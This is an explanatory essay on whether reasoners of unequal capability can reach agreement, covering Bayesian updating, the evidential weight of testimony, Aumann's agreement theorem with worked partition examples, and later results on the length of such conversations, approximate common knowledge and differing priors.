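# Can agents of very different capability reach agreement through evidence and testimony?

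## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Disagreement between agents of unequal capability is a topic in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and rational belief. In such a disagreement, one party knows more about the subject, reasons better about it, or can think of possibilities that have never occurred to the other. Philosophers ask what reason each party has to adopt the other's view. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about when reasoners who exchange opinions must converge.

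Suppose a hiker and a botanist stop beside a trail to discuss whether a shrub is Pacific poison oak, which causes a painful rash. Before they talk, the hiker puts the chance at 20%. The botanist, who has studied the species for years, puts it at 98%.

### What counts as agreement

By the strictest standard, two agents agree only if they end up with the same credence, which is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. The economist Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem is about this exact equality. By a looser standard, they agree if their credences are within a small margin, say five percentage points. This is easier to verify, since few people know their own credences to the nearest point.

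Agreement can also mean that the two are willing to act on the same view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates disagreement over whether a claim is true from disagreement over what to do, and either can occur without the other. If a rash is much worse than a short detour, the hiker will leave the shrub alone at 20%, just as the botanist does at 98%, so they already agree for practical purposes.

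A small difference in confidence can also matter, depending on the decision it affects. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) describes two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same literature. One gives 65% to theory A and 35% to theory B, and the other has the figures reversed. If the theories call for incompatible treatments, the patient's treatment depends on which doctor decides. The paper's two weather forecasters, who put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, are closer together, but they would still give opposite advice to someone who cancels a picnic whenever rain is more likely than not.

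The agreement must also come from evidence and testimony. A threat might make the hiker go along, but it would give the hiker no reason to think that the shrub is poison oak. Parties who agree through evidence and testimony can still agree on something false.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

The usual account of how credences should respond to evidence is Bayesian. Two norms form its core, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it. Credences should obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. And a reasoner who learns some evidence E should drop to zero every possibility that E rules out, then scale up the others by a common factor until they again add up to 1. The credence before this step is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. For a hypothesis H the procedure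 gives Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) the posterior. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it at all. The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

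The hiker now notices that the leaves grow in threes. Suppose all poison oak has such leaves and a quarter of the other shrubs along the trail do too. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.25, or 4. The hiker's prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 4, so the credence rises to 50%.

The rule does not settle where a reasoner should start. Christensen's doctors have the same evidence, but one cares more about a theory's simplicity and the other more about its fit with the data. Two equally capable people can disagree in this way, and philosophers dispute whether both can be fully rational.

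### Three kinds of capability gap

A difference in capability can affect different parts of this calculation. One reasoner may have more evidence to include in E, be better at working out what the evidence implies, or have hypotheses that the other has never considered. The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these differences can be useless for another.

Christensen illustrates a gap in evidence with a friend who has moderate credence that Christensen had cereal this morning, while Christensen vividly remembers having bacon and eggs. The friend's reasoning is fine, but she lacks some of Christensen's evidence. Seeing the greasy frying pan would do much to close the gap.

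Einstein's work on Mercury in 1915 illustrates a gap in inference. The philosopher of science John Earman, adapting an example of Clark Glymour's, points out that astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for at least fifty years. Einstein calculated that his new theory of general relativity entailed the anomaly, which Newton's theory did not, and he rightly became more confident in general relativity without any new observation. A colleague with the same data and theory, but without the mathematics, would have kept the old credence. More observations would not have helped this colleague, who needed the derivation in steps small enough to follow.

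This kind of gap is awkward for the Bayesian account itself. The laws of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, so a reasoner who obeyed them perfectly would have seen at once what relativity implied about Mercury. One repair treats the entailment as something Einstein learned and updates on it. Critics of this repair point out that Einstein must then have been less than certain of a logical truth beforehand, which seems to violate the laws of probability.

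A gap in hypotheses is different again, because the agent has not considered some possibility. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, imagines finding pears in the fridge and concluding that a roommate has probably been shopping. She then notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and thinks that Nina, a friend who grows pears, may have paid a surprise visit. Bayes' rule cannot produce this thought, because it only removes possibilities from a list and redistributes credence over the ones that remain, and Nina's visit was not on the list. Somebody who had never heard of Nina could not think of her by reasoning about the leaves, even with flawless logic, and would need someone to mention her.

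Even then the hearer has to decide how much credence to give the new hypothesis. A popular proposal is to keep the ratios among credences in the old hypotheses fixed. If the credences in two old hypotheses were in the ratio 1 to 2, adding a third with weight 1 lowers the credence in the first from a third to a quarter. But keeping the old ratios fixed doesn't determine how large the new weight should be. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object that a new hypothesis can reasonably change the old ratios. In Aronowitz's kitchen example, the thought that these are farm pears counts against the hypothesis that they were bought by a roommate who always shops at a big supermarket.

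Real specialists tend to be ahead in all of these ways at once. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, begins with a virologist who collects genetic data about a virus, builds models of how it spreads and compares the results with those of other experts. A layperson who asked only for the data would receive a file of sequences and learn nothing from it.

An agent is "stronger" or "weaker" only relative to a subject, and even within one subject each agent may have some advantage. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. She is a much better meteorologist than the listener, but only the listener knows about the seeding. The size of the gap also matters. Jäger does not count someone who is right 80% of the time as an epistemic authority (someone in a substantially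 better position to get the truth) for someone who is right 78% of the time. At the other extreme, a very wide gap can leave the layperson unable to follow the specialist's vocabulary, and so unable to gain much from the conversation.

### Handing over evidence and giving testimony

The botanist can try to convince the hiker in two ways. She can give evidence by turning over a leaf and pointing out the features that distinguish poison oak from its lookalikes, and the hiker then judges what the evidence supports. Or she can give testimony by saying only "that's poison oak", an assertion for the hiker to believe on her word.

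A hearer needs different abilities to learn from evidence and from testimony. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses David Owens's example of a mathematical theorem that one person has proved and another accepts on being told. A hearer who works through the proof needs some mathematics but no opinion about the prover. Taking the prover's word requires no mathematics, but carelessness or dishonesty on the prover's part would undermine the hearer's belief.

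In practice, evidence and testimony mix. If the botanist says that she saw the shrub in flower last spring and describes the flowers, she is offering evidence about the species, but the hiker has only her word that the flowers looked like that. People can share some evidence only through testimony. Christensen, for example, can share the memory of breakfast with a friend only by telling her about it.

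Philosophers disagree about what testimony gives a hearer. Some treat it as ordinary evidence, reasoning that speakers of this sort are usually right, so what this one said is probably true. Defenders of the assurance view reply that the speaker is giving the hearer a guarantee, which is not evidence. A guarantee has to be given intentionally, whereas a fingerprint is evidence even if it was left by accident. Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper has been assured of nothing, yet if she knows as much about the speaker as the intended hearer does, it is hard to see why her belief should be less well supported. The objection seems a good one, at least for questions about how confident to be, and it favours treating an assertion as an event with a likelihood ratio.

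### What an assertion is worth

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and a speaker would assert it 99% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. A hearer who knows these rates and hears the speaker assert the claim should raise their credence from 1% to 50%. In 10,000 such cases, the claim is true in 100, and the speaker asserts it in 99 of them. It is false in 9,900, and the speaker asserts it in 99 of those too, so half of the assertions are true. In odds form, the prior odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 99 give 1 to 1.

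This figure is lower than people often expect from so reliable a speaker, because the claim was so improbable beforehand that the testimony only raises it to even odds. From the hiker's prior of 20%, the same likelihood ratio gives odds of 99 to 4, or about 96%. This is within two points of the botanist's 98%, so the two now agree by every standard except exact equality, without the botanist having to explain anything. A neighbour who knows a little about plants, and whose word carries a likelihood ratio of 5, would bring the hiker only to about 56%.

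If a speaker would make the assertion whether or not it was true, the assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the prior of 1% stays at 1% however sincere or forceful the speaker is. Some philosophers define testimony so that it must be evidence for what it states. Elizabeth Fricker and Lackey reject this requirement because a speaker whom everyone knows to be hopeless on a subject can still testify about it. In likelihood terms, that speaker's testimony has a ratio of 1.

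How often someone speaks up does not by itself determine how strong their testimony is. A cautious speaker might assert a true claim of this kind 10% of the time and a false one once in 10,000. Their likelihood ratio is 1,000, so their assertion would raise the hearer's probability for the claim from 1% to 91%. If a different speaker has already raised it to 50%, a second speaker with a ratio of 99, whose errors are independent of the first speaker's, would raise it to 99%. If the second speaker merely repeats what the first one said, the hearer learns nothing more and should stay at 50%.

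All of this assumes that the hearer knows how reliable the speaker is. Usually the hearer has to estimate that too, and the assertion itself is evidence about it. Suppose the hearer is 90% confident that the speaker is the 99-to-1 kind, and otherwise thinks that the speaker asserts such claims half the time, whether or not they are true. If the speaker asserts the 1% claim, the hearer's credence in it should rise to only about 14%, and confidence in the speaker's reliability should fall from 90% to about 26%. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare several Bayesian models of how a hearer should weigh a source's reliability. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people do something similar, revising their view of a source according to how expected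 its claim is.

However, an improbable claim does not always make a speaker less credible. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) gives the exception of a fair lottery, where the outcome is improbable only because it is so specific. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets, the prior probability that ticket 4,017 won is one in 10,000. If a newsreader announces the wrong number 1% of the time, a mistaken announcement could name any of the 9,999 losing tickets, so the chance of hearing "4,017" by mistake is about one in a million. A hearer who is told "4,017" should therefore be 99% confident that this ticket won.

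When a stronger reasoner says something surprising, a weaker one can have difficulty telling why it is surprising. The speaker may be wrong, or may equally have evidence the listener lacks, draw inferences the listener can't, or consider hypotheses the listener hasn't thought of.

### The two directions of the question

Christensen treats one kind of disagreement as easy. If a person has reason to believe that a friend has more evidence, or is likely to respond to it better, that person should revise their own belief on learning what the friend believes. It is harder to say when a weaker reasoner has such a reason to believe a stronger one. To calculate how much an assertion should change their belief, the hearer needs an estimate of how often the speaker would make it if it were false. A hearer who cannot judge the subject directly has to get that estimate some other way.

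The opposite question is what could lead a strong reasoner to accept another's belief. Someone who already has all of the other party's evidence, and can predict what the other will conclude from it, learns nothing from hearing the conclusion. The testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the listener, even if the speaker is honest and competent. The speaker's belief can change the listener's only if it conveys information the listener lacks, as the cloud-seeder's does for the forecaster.

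## Why common knowledge of opinions forces agreement

A stated credence can carry information about the speaker's evidence even when the speaker gives no reasons. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two have seen completely different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

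### Information partitions and common knowledge

Aumann's model has a list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. Each agent has an information partition, which divides this list into cells. The agent knows which cell contains the actual state but cannot tell the states in that cell apart, so an agent with smaller cells knows more.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) gives an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and two agents, here called Alice and Bob. Alice learns only which of the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the actual state. Bob learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. They want to know whether the event {3,4} has occurred, meaning that the actual state is 3 or 4. The actual state is 1, so Alice knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and her credence in the event is 1/3. Bob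 can't rule out 4 either, so his credence is 1/2.

For a fact to be common knowledge, everyone must know it and also know that the others know it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, illustrates this with a puzzle about muddy children. In the smallest version, two children have muddy foreheads and each can see only the other's, so both know that at least one forehead is muddy. If their teacher asks who is sure of having a muddy forehead, neither can answer, however many times the teacher asks. Now the teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks again. Neither child answers the first time, but both answer the second time, because each has reasoned that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen that and answered at once. Both children already knew what the teacher announced, but after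 the announcement each also knew that the other knew it.

In Aumann's model, an event is common knowledge only if it contains every state that can be reached from the true state by a chain of possibilities. Each step in a chain goes from one state to another that an agent couldn't rule out in the first. In state 1, Alice can't rule out 3. In state 3, Bob couldn't rule out 4; in 4, Alice couldn't rule out 6; in 6, Bob couldn't rule out 8; and in 8, Alice couldn't rule out 9. The chains here reach all nine states, so before Alice and Bob speak, nothing is common knowledge except the set-up. Both know that the state isn't 9, and each knows that the other knows it, but it still isn't common knowledge.

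### The theorem and its proof

Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence" because the proof is so short once the definitions are in place. Let M be the set of all states that the chains reach from the actual one. M can be divided exactly into whole cells of Alice's partition, and also into whole cells of Bob's.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence in an event E is q. Then she must have credence q in every one of her cells inside M, since otherwise somebody on the chain would consider it possible that her credence was different. So for each such cell C:

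P(E and C) = q × P(C)

Adding these equations over all of Alice's cells in M gives P(E and M) = q × P(M), so Alice's credence q is P(E | M), the probability of E given M. By the same argument, Bob's credence is also P(E | M), so the two credences are equal.

The same reasoning applies to left-handed pupils in a school. If 40% of the pupils in every classroom are left-handed, then 40% of the school is. If the same pupils are also divided into sports teams, and every team has the same proportion of left-handers, that proportion must be 40% too. The common prior ensures that Alice and Bob are counting the same pupils.

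Two agents can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. The first agent can tell only whether the state is in {a,b} or {c,d}, and the second only whether it is in {a,b,c} or {d}. If the actual state is a, the first agent's credence in the event {a,d} is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's credence. They can still differ because the second agent can't rule out c, and in c the first agent would not know whether the second's credence was 1/3 or 1.

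### How a conversation creates common knowledge

Alice and Bob can make their credences common knowledge by announcing them in turn, provided each updates on what the other announces. In the nine-state example, the conversation goes like this:

| Announcement | States it rules out | States still possible for a listener |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
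| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Bob's reply of 1/2 rules out states 5 and 6 because of what Alice had already said. In either state, he would have started with the cell {5,6,7,8}, and her first announcement would have narrowed it to 5 and 6. The event occurs in neither, so he would have answered 0. If the state were 4, Bob's reply would have left Alice with that state alone, and she would have been certain whether the event had occurred. When she repeats 1/3, Bob learns that the state isn't 4 and lowers his own probability to 1/3.

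Alice never changes her number, and she persuades Bob by repeating it. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong contrasts this with haggling, where two people with different figures meet somewhere between them, and adds that a person who tries the procedure is likely to get stuck. The hearer has to work out what the speaker must have seen to hold the credence they stated after everything said so far, and with realistic evidence this quickly becomes too hard.

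For ideal reasoners with finitely many states, the process always ends. Each informative announcement splits at least one cell, cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states can be split only finitely many times. The process can still be long. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct cases in which each agent keeps announcing the same credence, in conflict with the other's, until they agree at the last step.

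### How many announcements it takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that such conversations need not be hopelessly long, at least when approximate agreement is enough. Aaronson had suspected that they might be, which would explain why honest people go on disagreeing. If two agents with a shared prior take turns announcing their current credences, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages their credences lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as measured by that prior. Agreement within 25 percentage points with probability 75% takes at most 64 messages, and agreement within five points with probability 90% takes at most 4,000.

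The amount that either agent knows does not appear in the formula. The reason involves an agent's average squared credence, which is the square of the credence the agent would have in each state, averaged over all the states. After each announcement, the hearer's new average exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between the speaker's credence and the hearer's new one. As long as those two credences differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average rises by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, because credences can't, so it can rise this much at most 1/(δε²) times. In the nine-state dialogue the averages are 2/27, 3/27, 4/27 and 4/27, and they stop rising when Alice and Bob agree.

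The agents don't have to state their exact credences. Aaronson imagines an onlooker who has the same prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private evidence. Each agent only has to report whether their credence is well above the onlooker's, well below it, or close to it. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant is much larger. In another case Aaronson constructs, announcing current credences takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while two short, deliberately noisy messages would be enough.

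The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ under the agents' own prior, so they can both expect to agree and still fail to if the actual state is one they both thought extremely unlikely. The bound also limits only the number of messages, not the effort of interpreting them, though Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power could in principle simulate the conversation.

### Agents who know different amounts

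Aumann's proof does not depend on the sizes of the cells, so Alice could know vastly more than Bob. Agreement is easiest when one agent knows everything the other does and more. Each of the weaker agent's cells then consists of whole cells of the stronger agent. When the stronger agent announces a credence of q, the weaker agent keeps only the cells in which the stronger agent would have announced q. The event has probability q in each of these cells, and therefore in all of them together. The weaker agent therefore adopts q in one step, without finding out which cell the stronger agent is in. The stronger agent learns nothing from the reply.

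If the botanist has noticed everything about the shrub that the hiker has, and they share a prior, then the hiker should go straight from 20% to 98% on hearing the botanist say "98%". For the hiker, that announcement has a likelihood ratio of 196, because it raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 49 to 1. The hiker doesn't need to know any botany, but does need to be sure that the botanist hasn't overlooked anything the hiker noticed.

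Reaching agreement is less simple when each person has evidence the other lacks. In Aumann's example, two people start with the same uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each tosses it privately. Someone who has tossed it once and seen heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If one person announces 2/3 and the other 1/3, neither knows how many tosses the other has made, and each may be inclined to give more weight to their own. By the theorem, further announcements will still lead them to agree, but only because they also share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to get. Each therefore needs a view about how much the other knows, as well as about the coin.

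More generally, each agent must know the other's partition to interpret an announcement. Aumann replies that this requirement adds no further assumption, because a full description of a state includes what each person would learn in it. Aaronson points out that, in practice, a mind that can store n bits would seem to need more than n bits to reason about every possible state of another mind of the same size. He does not solve this problem, but suggests that only a small part of each mind will be relevant to any one conversation. The problem seems worse for a weaker mind trying to model a stronger one.

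### Predicting the other person's reply

Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice, having heard this, replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. According to Aaronson, most people in Alice's place would instead expect Bob to move up only a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%.

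The reason is the same as in the school example. Among all the states in which Alice would have said 90% at this point, the event occurs in 90%, weighted by probability. However Bob's private evidence divides those states into groups, his credences across the groups must average 90%. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) concludes more generally that agents with common priors cannot publicly anticipate the direction in which others will disagree with them. An ideal disagreement would therefore look like a random walk, with each new opinion as likely to overshoot as to fall short, on average.

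The result needs the word "publicly". Aaronson also states it for Alice's private expectation, but that version is false, as the nine-state dialogue shows. When Alice first says 1/3, she knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and that Bob will reply 1/2 in all three, so she can foresee exactly how he will disagree with her. A listener who has heard "1/3" but lacks her private evidence considers states 1 to 6 possible. Bob would say 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, so for this listener his expected reply is 1/3. The bound on the number of messages needs only the public version, so it still holds.

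If Alice announces her forecast of Bob's reply, she makes it wrong. If she says, "My credence is 1/3, and I expect you to say 1/2," Bob can tell that she is in {1,2,3}, because in {4,5,6}, her other cell with a credence of 1/3, she would have forecast an average reply of 1/6. He then says 1/3 instead of 1/2. A stronger reasoner may often be in Alice's position, able to see how a weaker one will misread a bare number, and explaining the expected misreading can be more useful than repeating the number.

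In *Might Disagreement Fade Like Violence?*, Hanson notes that people foresee disagreements all the time, and concludes that in these disputes at least one party isn't mainly trying to be accurate. That conclusion doesn't follow if the foresight is private, as Alice's is. It is more plausible for two people who have argued for years and could each announce in advance what the other will say.

### Agreement without truth or pooled knowledge

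Exchanging credences improves accuracy on average, but it can make an agent less accurate in a particular case. The nine-state conversation ends with both agents at 1/3 for an event that has not occurred. If the actual state had been 3, the event would have occurred, but the agents would have made the same four announcements and still settled on 1/3. Bob, who began at 1/2, would have ended further from the truth.

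Alice and Bob would have reached a credence of at least 1/3 by pooling all their evidence. Agents can also agree on a credence that leaves out most of what they know. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give an example that amounts to two coins. Alice sees one fair coin flip, Bob sees another, and the question is whether the two coins match. Whatever they see, each has a credence of 1/2. This is common knowledge from the start, so they agree, and they can announce "1/2" to each other forever without learning anything. If they said "heads" or "tails" instead, both would be certain of the answer.

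Something similar can happen to a patient with an odd symptom and a doctor who knows of a rare disease. The patient doesn't know that the symptom indicates the disease, and the doctor hasn't heard about the symptom, so both think the disease is very unlikely. They will keep agreeing until one of them mentions something more specific than a probability.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such failures are mathematically rare, in that for almost every prior, a single exchange of exact credences brings both agents to the pooled answer. If Bob's coin landed heads 51% of the time, Alice would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, and Bob could infer her result from her number. But if she rounded to the nearest five points, she would say 50% either way, and he could not. People do round, so the theorem offers little reassurance about agreement in practice.

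Even two people who start with the same credence can learn from each other. The LessWrong review gives the example of a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with the two possibilities equally likely at first. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her confidence, Benjamin's rises to about 94%, because she may have seen the other flip. Telling each other which flips they saw would leave both at 90% if they saw the same one and bring both to about 99% if they saw different ones.

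Under some conditions, agreement does guarantee that the agents have pooled their evidence. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves this for evidence with diminishing returns, where each piece improves the estimate less when one already has the others. Readings from two thermometers in the same room have diminishing returns, while two halves of a password, like the two coins, have increasing returns. Suppose Alice and Bob agree exactly, and their shared credence is common knowledge. An onlooker who has heard only their conversation then has the same credence. So adding Bob's private evidence to the conversation alone would not improve the onlooker's estimate. If returns still diminish given what the two have said, his evidence can't help more when added to Alice's, so pooling would not improve their estimate either. The paper extends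 this result to approximate agreement, showing that agents with nearly equal estimates are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling their evidence.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for evidence that is independent given the answer, so that likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the prior is 20%, Alice's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and Bob's has a ratio of 3. Alice announces 50%, and Bob works out her ratio from that. He then multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 4 by both ratios to get 3 to 1, or 75%. The coins fail this condition as well, because anyone who knows that they match can infer one from the other.

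A weaker guarantee holds without any assumption about the prior. Collina and colleagues show that when two Bayesians agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of their pieces of evidence. In the coin example, the best weighted sum ignores both coins and is 1/2, so the guarantee ensures only that their estimate is at least as accurate as always guessing 1/2.

### When opinions are only nearly common knowledge

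Real people are unlikely to have perfect common knowledge of each other's exact credences, because they mishear each other and are unsure what the other took in. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) shows that the theorem does not fail as soon as common knowledge is slightly imperfect. If it did, it would have little practical interest.

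They allow two sorts of error, δ and ε, which are different from Aaronson's δ and ε. Take a situation in which Alice and Bob's credences are supposed to be common knowledge. Neither has to recognise the situation perfectly, but what each can recognise must differ from it by no more than a fraction δ of its probability. The credences may also differ from their supposed values in up to a fraction ε of the situation. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the two credences differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), which is about three percentage points when both errors are 1%.

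If it is only nearly common knowledge that each credence lies in some range, the possible gap between the credences grows by the ranges' combined width. Two five-point ranges would raise the bound from three points to about 13. Earlier theorems had a similar form but applied only to countable probability spaces, whereas these theorems also cover continuous quantities.

The guarantee is looser for a conversation over a noisy channel, in which each agent hears the other's credence with some random error. If the error has a standard deviation of one percentage point and the event has a prior of 50%, the bound allows a root-mean-square difference of up to ten points between the final credences. Real conversations might do better, since this is only an upper limit, but a guarantee of agreement within a point or two would require very little noise.

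### What else has to be common knowledge

These approximate theorems keep Aumann's other assumptions fixed. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that several of them are stronger than they look. Besides Alice and Bob sharing a prior and updating on it correctly, it must be common knowledge which prior they share, that each updates on it by Bayes' rule, that each updates only on truths, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman is motivated by scientists and jurors who know each other's opinions thoroughly and still differ, without seeming irrational. For each assumption, Lederman describes agents who disagree because they lack common knowledge of it, even though their credences are common knowledge.

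The example about updating bears most directly on agents of unequal capability. There are six equally likely states, and Arnheim and Diotima are considering the event {1,6}. Arnheim can tell only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, so his credence is 1/3 either way. Diotima can tell only whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. The actual state is 1, and she correctly concludes that the probability is 1/2. If the state were in {3,4,5,6}, the correct answer would be 1/4, but she would reason badly and still say 1/2. Since she would say 1/2 in every state, Arnheim learns nothing from hearing it and reasonably stays at 1/3. She has reasoned perfectly and knows more than he does, but he can't rule out state 3, in which she would have made that mistake.

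The example relies on a coincidence, because Diotima's mistaken figure happens to equal her correct one. If the mistaken figure had been 0.6, her saying 1/2 would have shown Arnheim that she was reasoning properly, and he would have adopted her credence. Lederman concedes that examples of this kind feel artificial, but the coincidence isn't so unusual in ordinary conversation. An expert and an overconfident amateur might both say they are 98% sure, and a hearer who can't tell them apart has to allow for either possibility.

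Limited perception can have a similar effect. Lederman imagines Clarisse looking at a rectangle from a distance, unable to distinguish sizes that differ by less than 0.6 centimetres. Walter hasn't seen it at all. There are eight equally likely scenarios, and the event occurs in five of them, so Walter's credence is 5/8. In every scenario, the event includes exactly half of the possibilities that Clarisse can't exclude, so her credence is always 1/2. Both figures are common knowledge. Aumann's proof doesn't apply because Clarisse's sets of possibilities overlap. A middling rectangle belongs to several of them, so they can't be added up as separate classrooms can. She also doesn't know exactly which sizes she has ruled out. If she did, she could often deduce the rectangle's size. Agents who don't realise that they don't know something are less of a problem, since Dov Samet extended the theorem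 to them.

Another of Lederman's examples shows that two people who share a prior can still openly disagree if they lack common knowledge that they share it. Evens and Odds each assign equal probability to six states, numbered 1 to 6, and consider whether the state's number is even. Evens has credence 1/2 in every state. Odds learns only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. It is actually in {1,2,3}, so his credence is 1/3. Had it been in {4,5,6}, he would have had a different prior, weighted towards 5, and his credence would still have been 1/3. Because each person's credence is the same in every state, both credences can be common knowledge even though they differ.

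Common knowledge that they share a prior isn't enough to solve this. In another of Lederman's examples, Leo and Ulrich have that, as well as common knowledge that they both update correctly, yet they remain at 2/3 and 1/2. They lack common knowledge of which prior they share. In some states, both know which one it is, but Leo doesn't know whether Ulrich knows.

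## Whether different minds must start from the same prior

The agreement theorems all assume that the agents share a prior. Agents with different priors can see the same evidence, reason perfectly and know each other's credences, and still disagree.

### When shared evidence is enough

Suppose two hikers with the same evidence look at the shrub, and one starts at 20% that it is poison oak while the other starts at 60%. Both then notice the leaves in threes, with their likelihood ratio of 4. The first hiker rises to 50%, as before, while the second's odds go from 3 to 2 up to 6 to 1, or about 86%. If they already know each other's priors, sharing these figures won't change either hiker's estimate.

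The second hiker's odds started at six times the first's, and they will stay that way as long as the two see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio. But a sixfold difference in odds makes less difference to their probabilities as both approach certainty. After two more clues as strong as the leaves, the hikers would be at 94% and 99%.

Leonard Savage, who founded much of the modern theory of subjective probability, thought that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative, according to Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Someone who started at one in a trillion would need 20 clues like the leaves just to reach even odds. Someone who started at exactly zero would stay there forever, since Bayes' rule can only multiply the zero. A person has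 no credence in a hypothesis they have never thought of, so the rule has nothing to multiply.

The hikers also agreed about what the leaves meant, but people often disagree about what their evidence means. Suppose Nora and Felix each give a new drug a 50% chance of working, and both follow the published trials. They both think that if the researchers are honest, 70% of trials will favour the drug if it works and 30% if it doesn't, but if the researchers are biased, 70% will favour it either way. Nora puts the chance of bias at 10% and Felix puts it at 90%. After thousands of trials, 70% have favoured the drug. This rules out only the combination of honest researchers and a useless drug. Nora's credence that the drug works rises to 91% and Felix's to 53%, and further trials of the same kind will not change either.

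Nora and Felix started with the same credence in the drug, so their disagreement came from the shared evidence. They do agree that the next trial has a 70% chance of favouring the drug. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees this kind of agreement between people who give zero probability to the same events. But as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, people usually care more about what produces the next signal than about the signal itself, and the theorem does not cover agreement about that.

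Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) show in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that two people with different priors will converge if both are certain that the signals are right more often than not, even if they disagree about how much more often. If both instead give some probability to every possible level of accuracy, including levels at which the signals are usually wrong, they will never fully agree, and they can foresee this before seeing any evidence.

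The 2016 paper shows that even a tiny doubt about how to interpret signals can leave a substantial disagreement. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites will suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere in the country, they will suspect their instruments. Two people who interpret ordinary results in the same way may react differently to results that both thought almost impossible. Each can then be nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not. This depends on how quickly the probabilities they give to signal frequencies fall as the frequencies become more surprising. If they fall as fast as the tails of a normal distribution, the disagreement vanishes along with the doubt, but with fatter tails it can remain. The two people's beliefs may also stay close for a long time before they separate, so a long record of agreement doesn't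 guarantee future agreement.

### The case for a common prior

Experience, then, won't always give people a common starting point. Some economists argue that rational people must have one anyway. They call this the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Aumann (1987) explains in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that people can have different credences, but only differences in information and experience should produce them. On this view, if Nora and Felix disagree about how likely the researchers are to be biased, at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't.

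Aumann was willing to count upbringing and genetic makeup as information. This makes the assumption of a common prior easier to believe, but it also requires more of people, since someone who is gloomy by nature would have to treat the gloominess as evidence and consider what it is evidence of.

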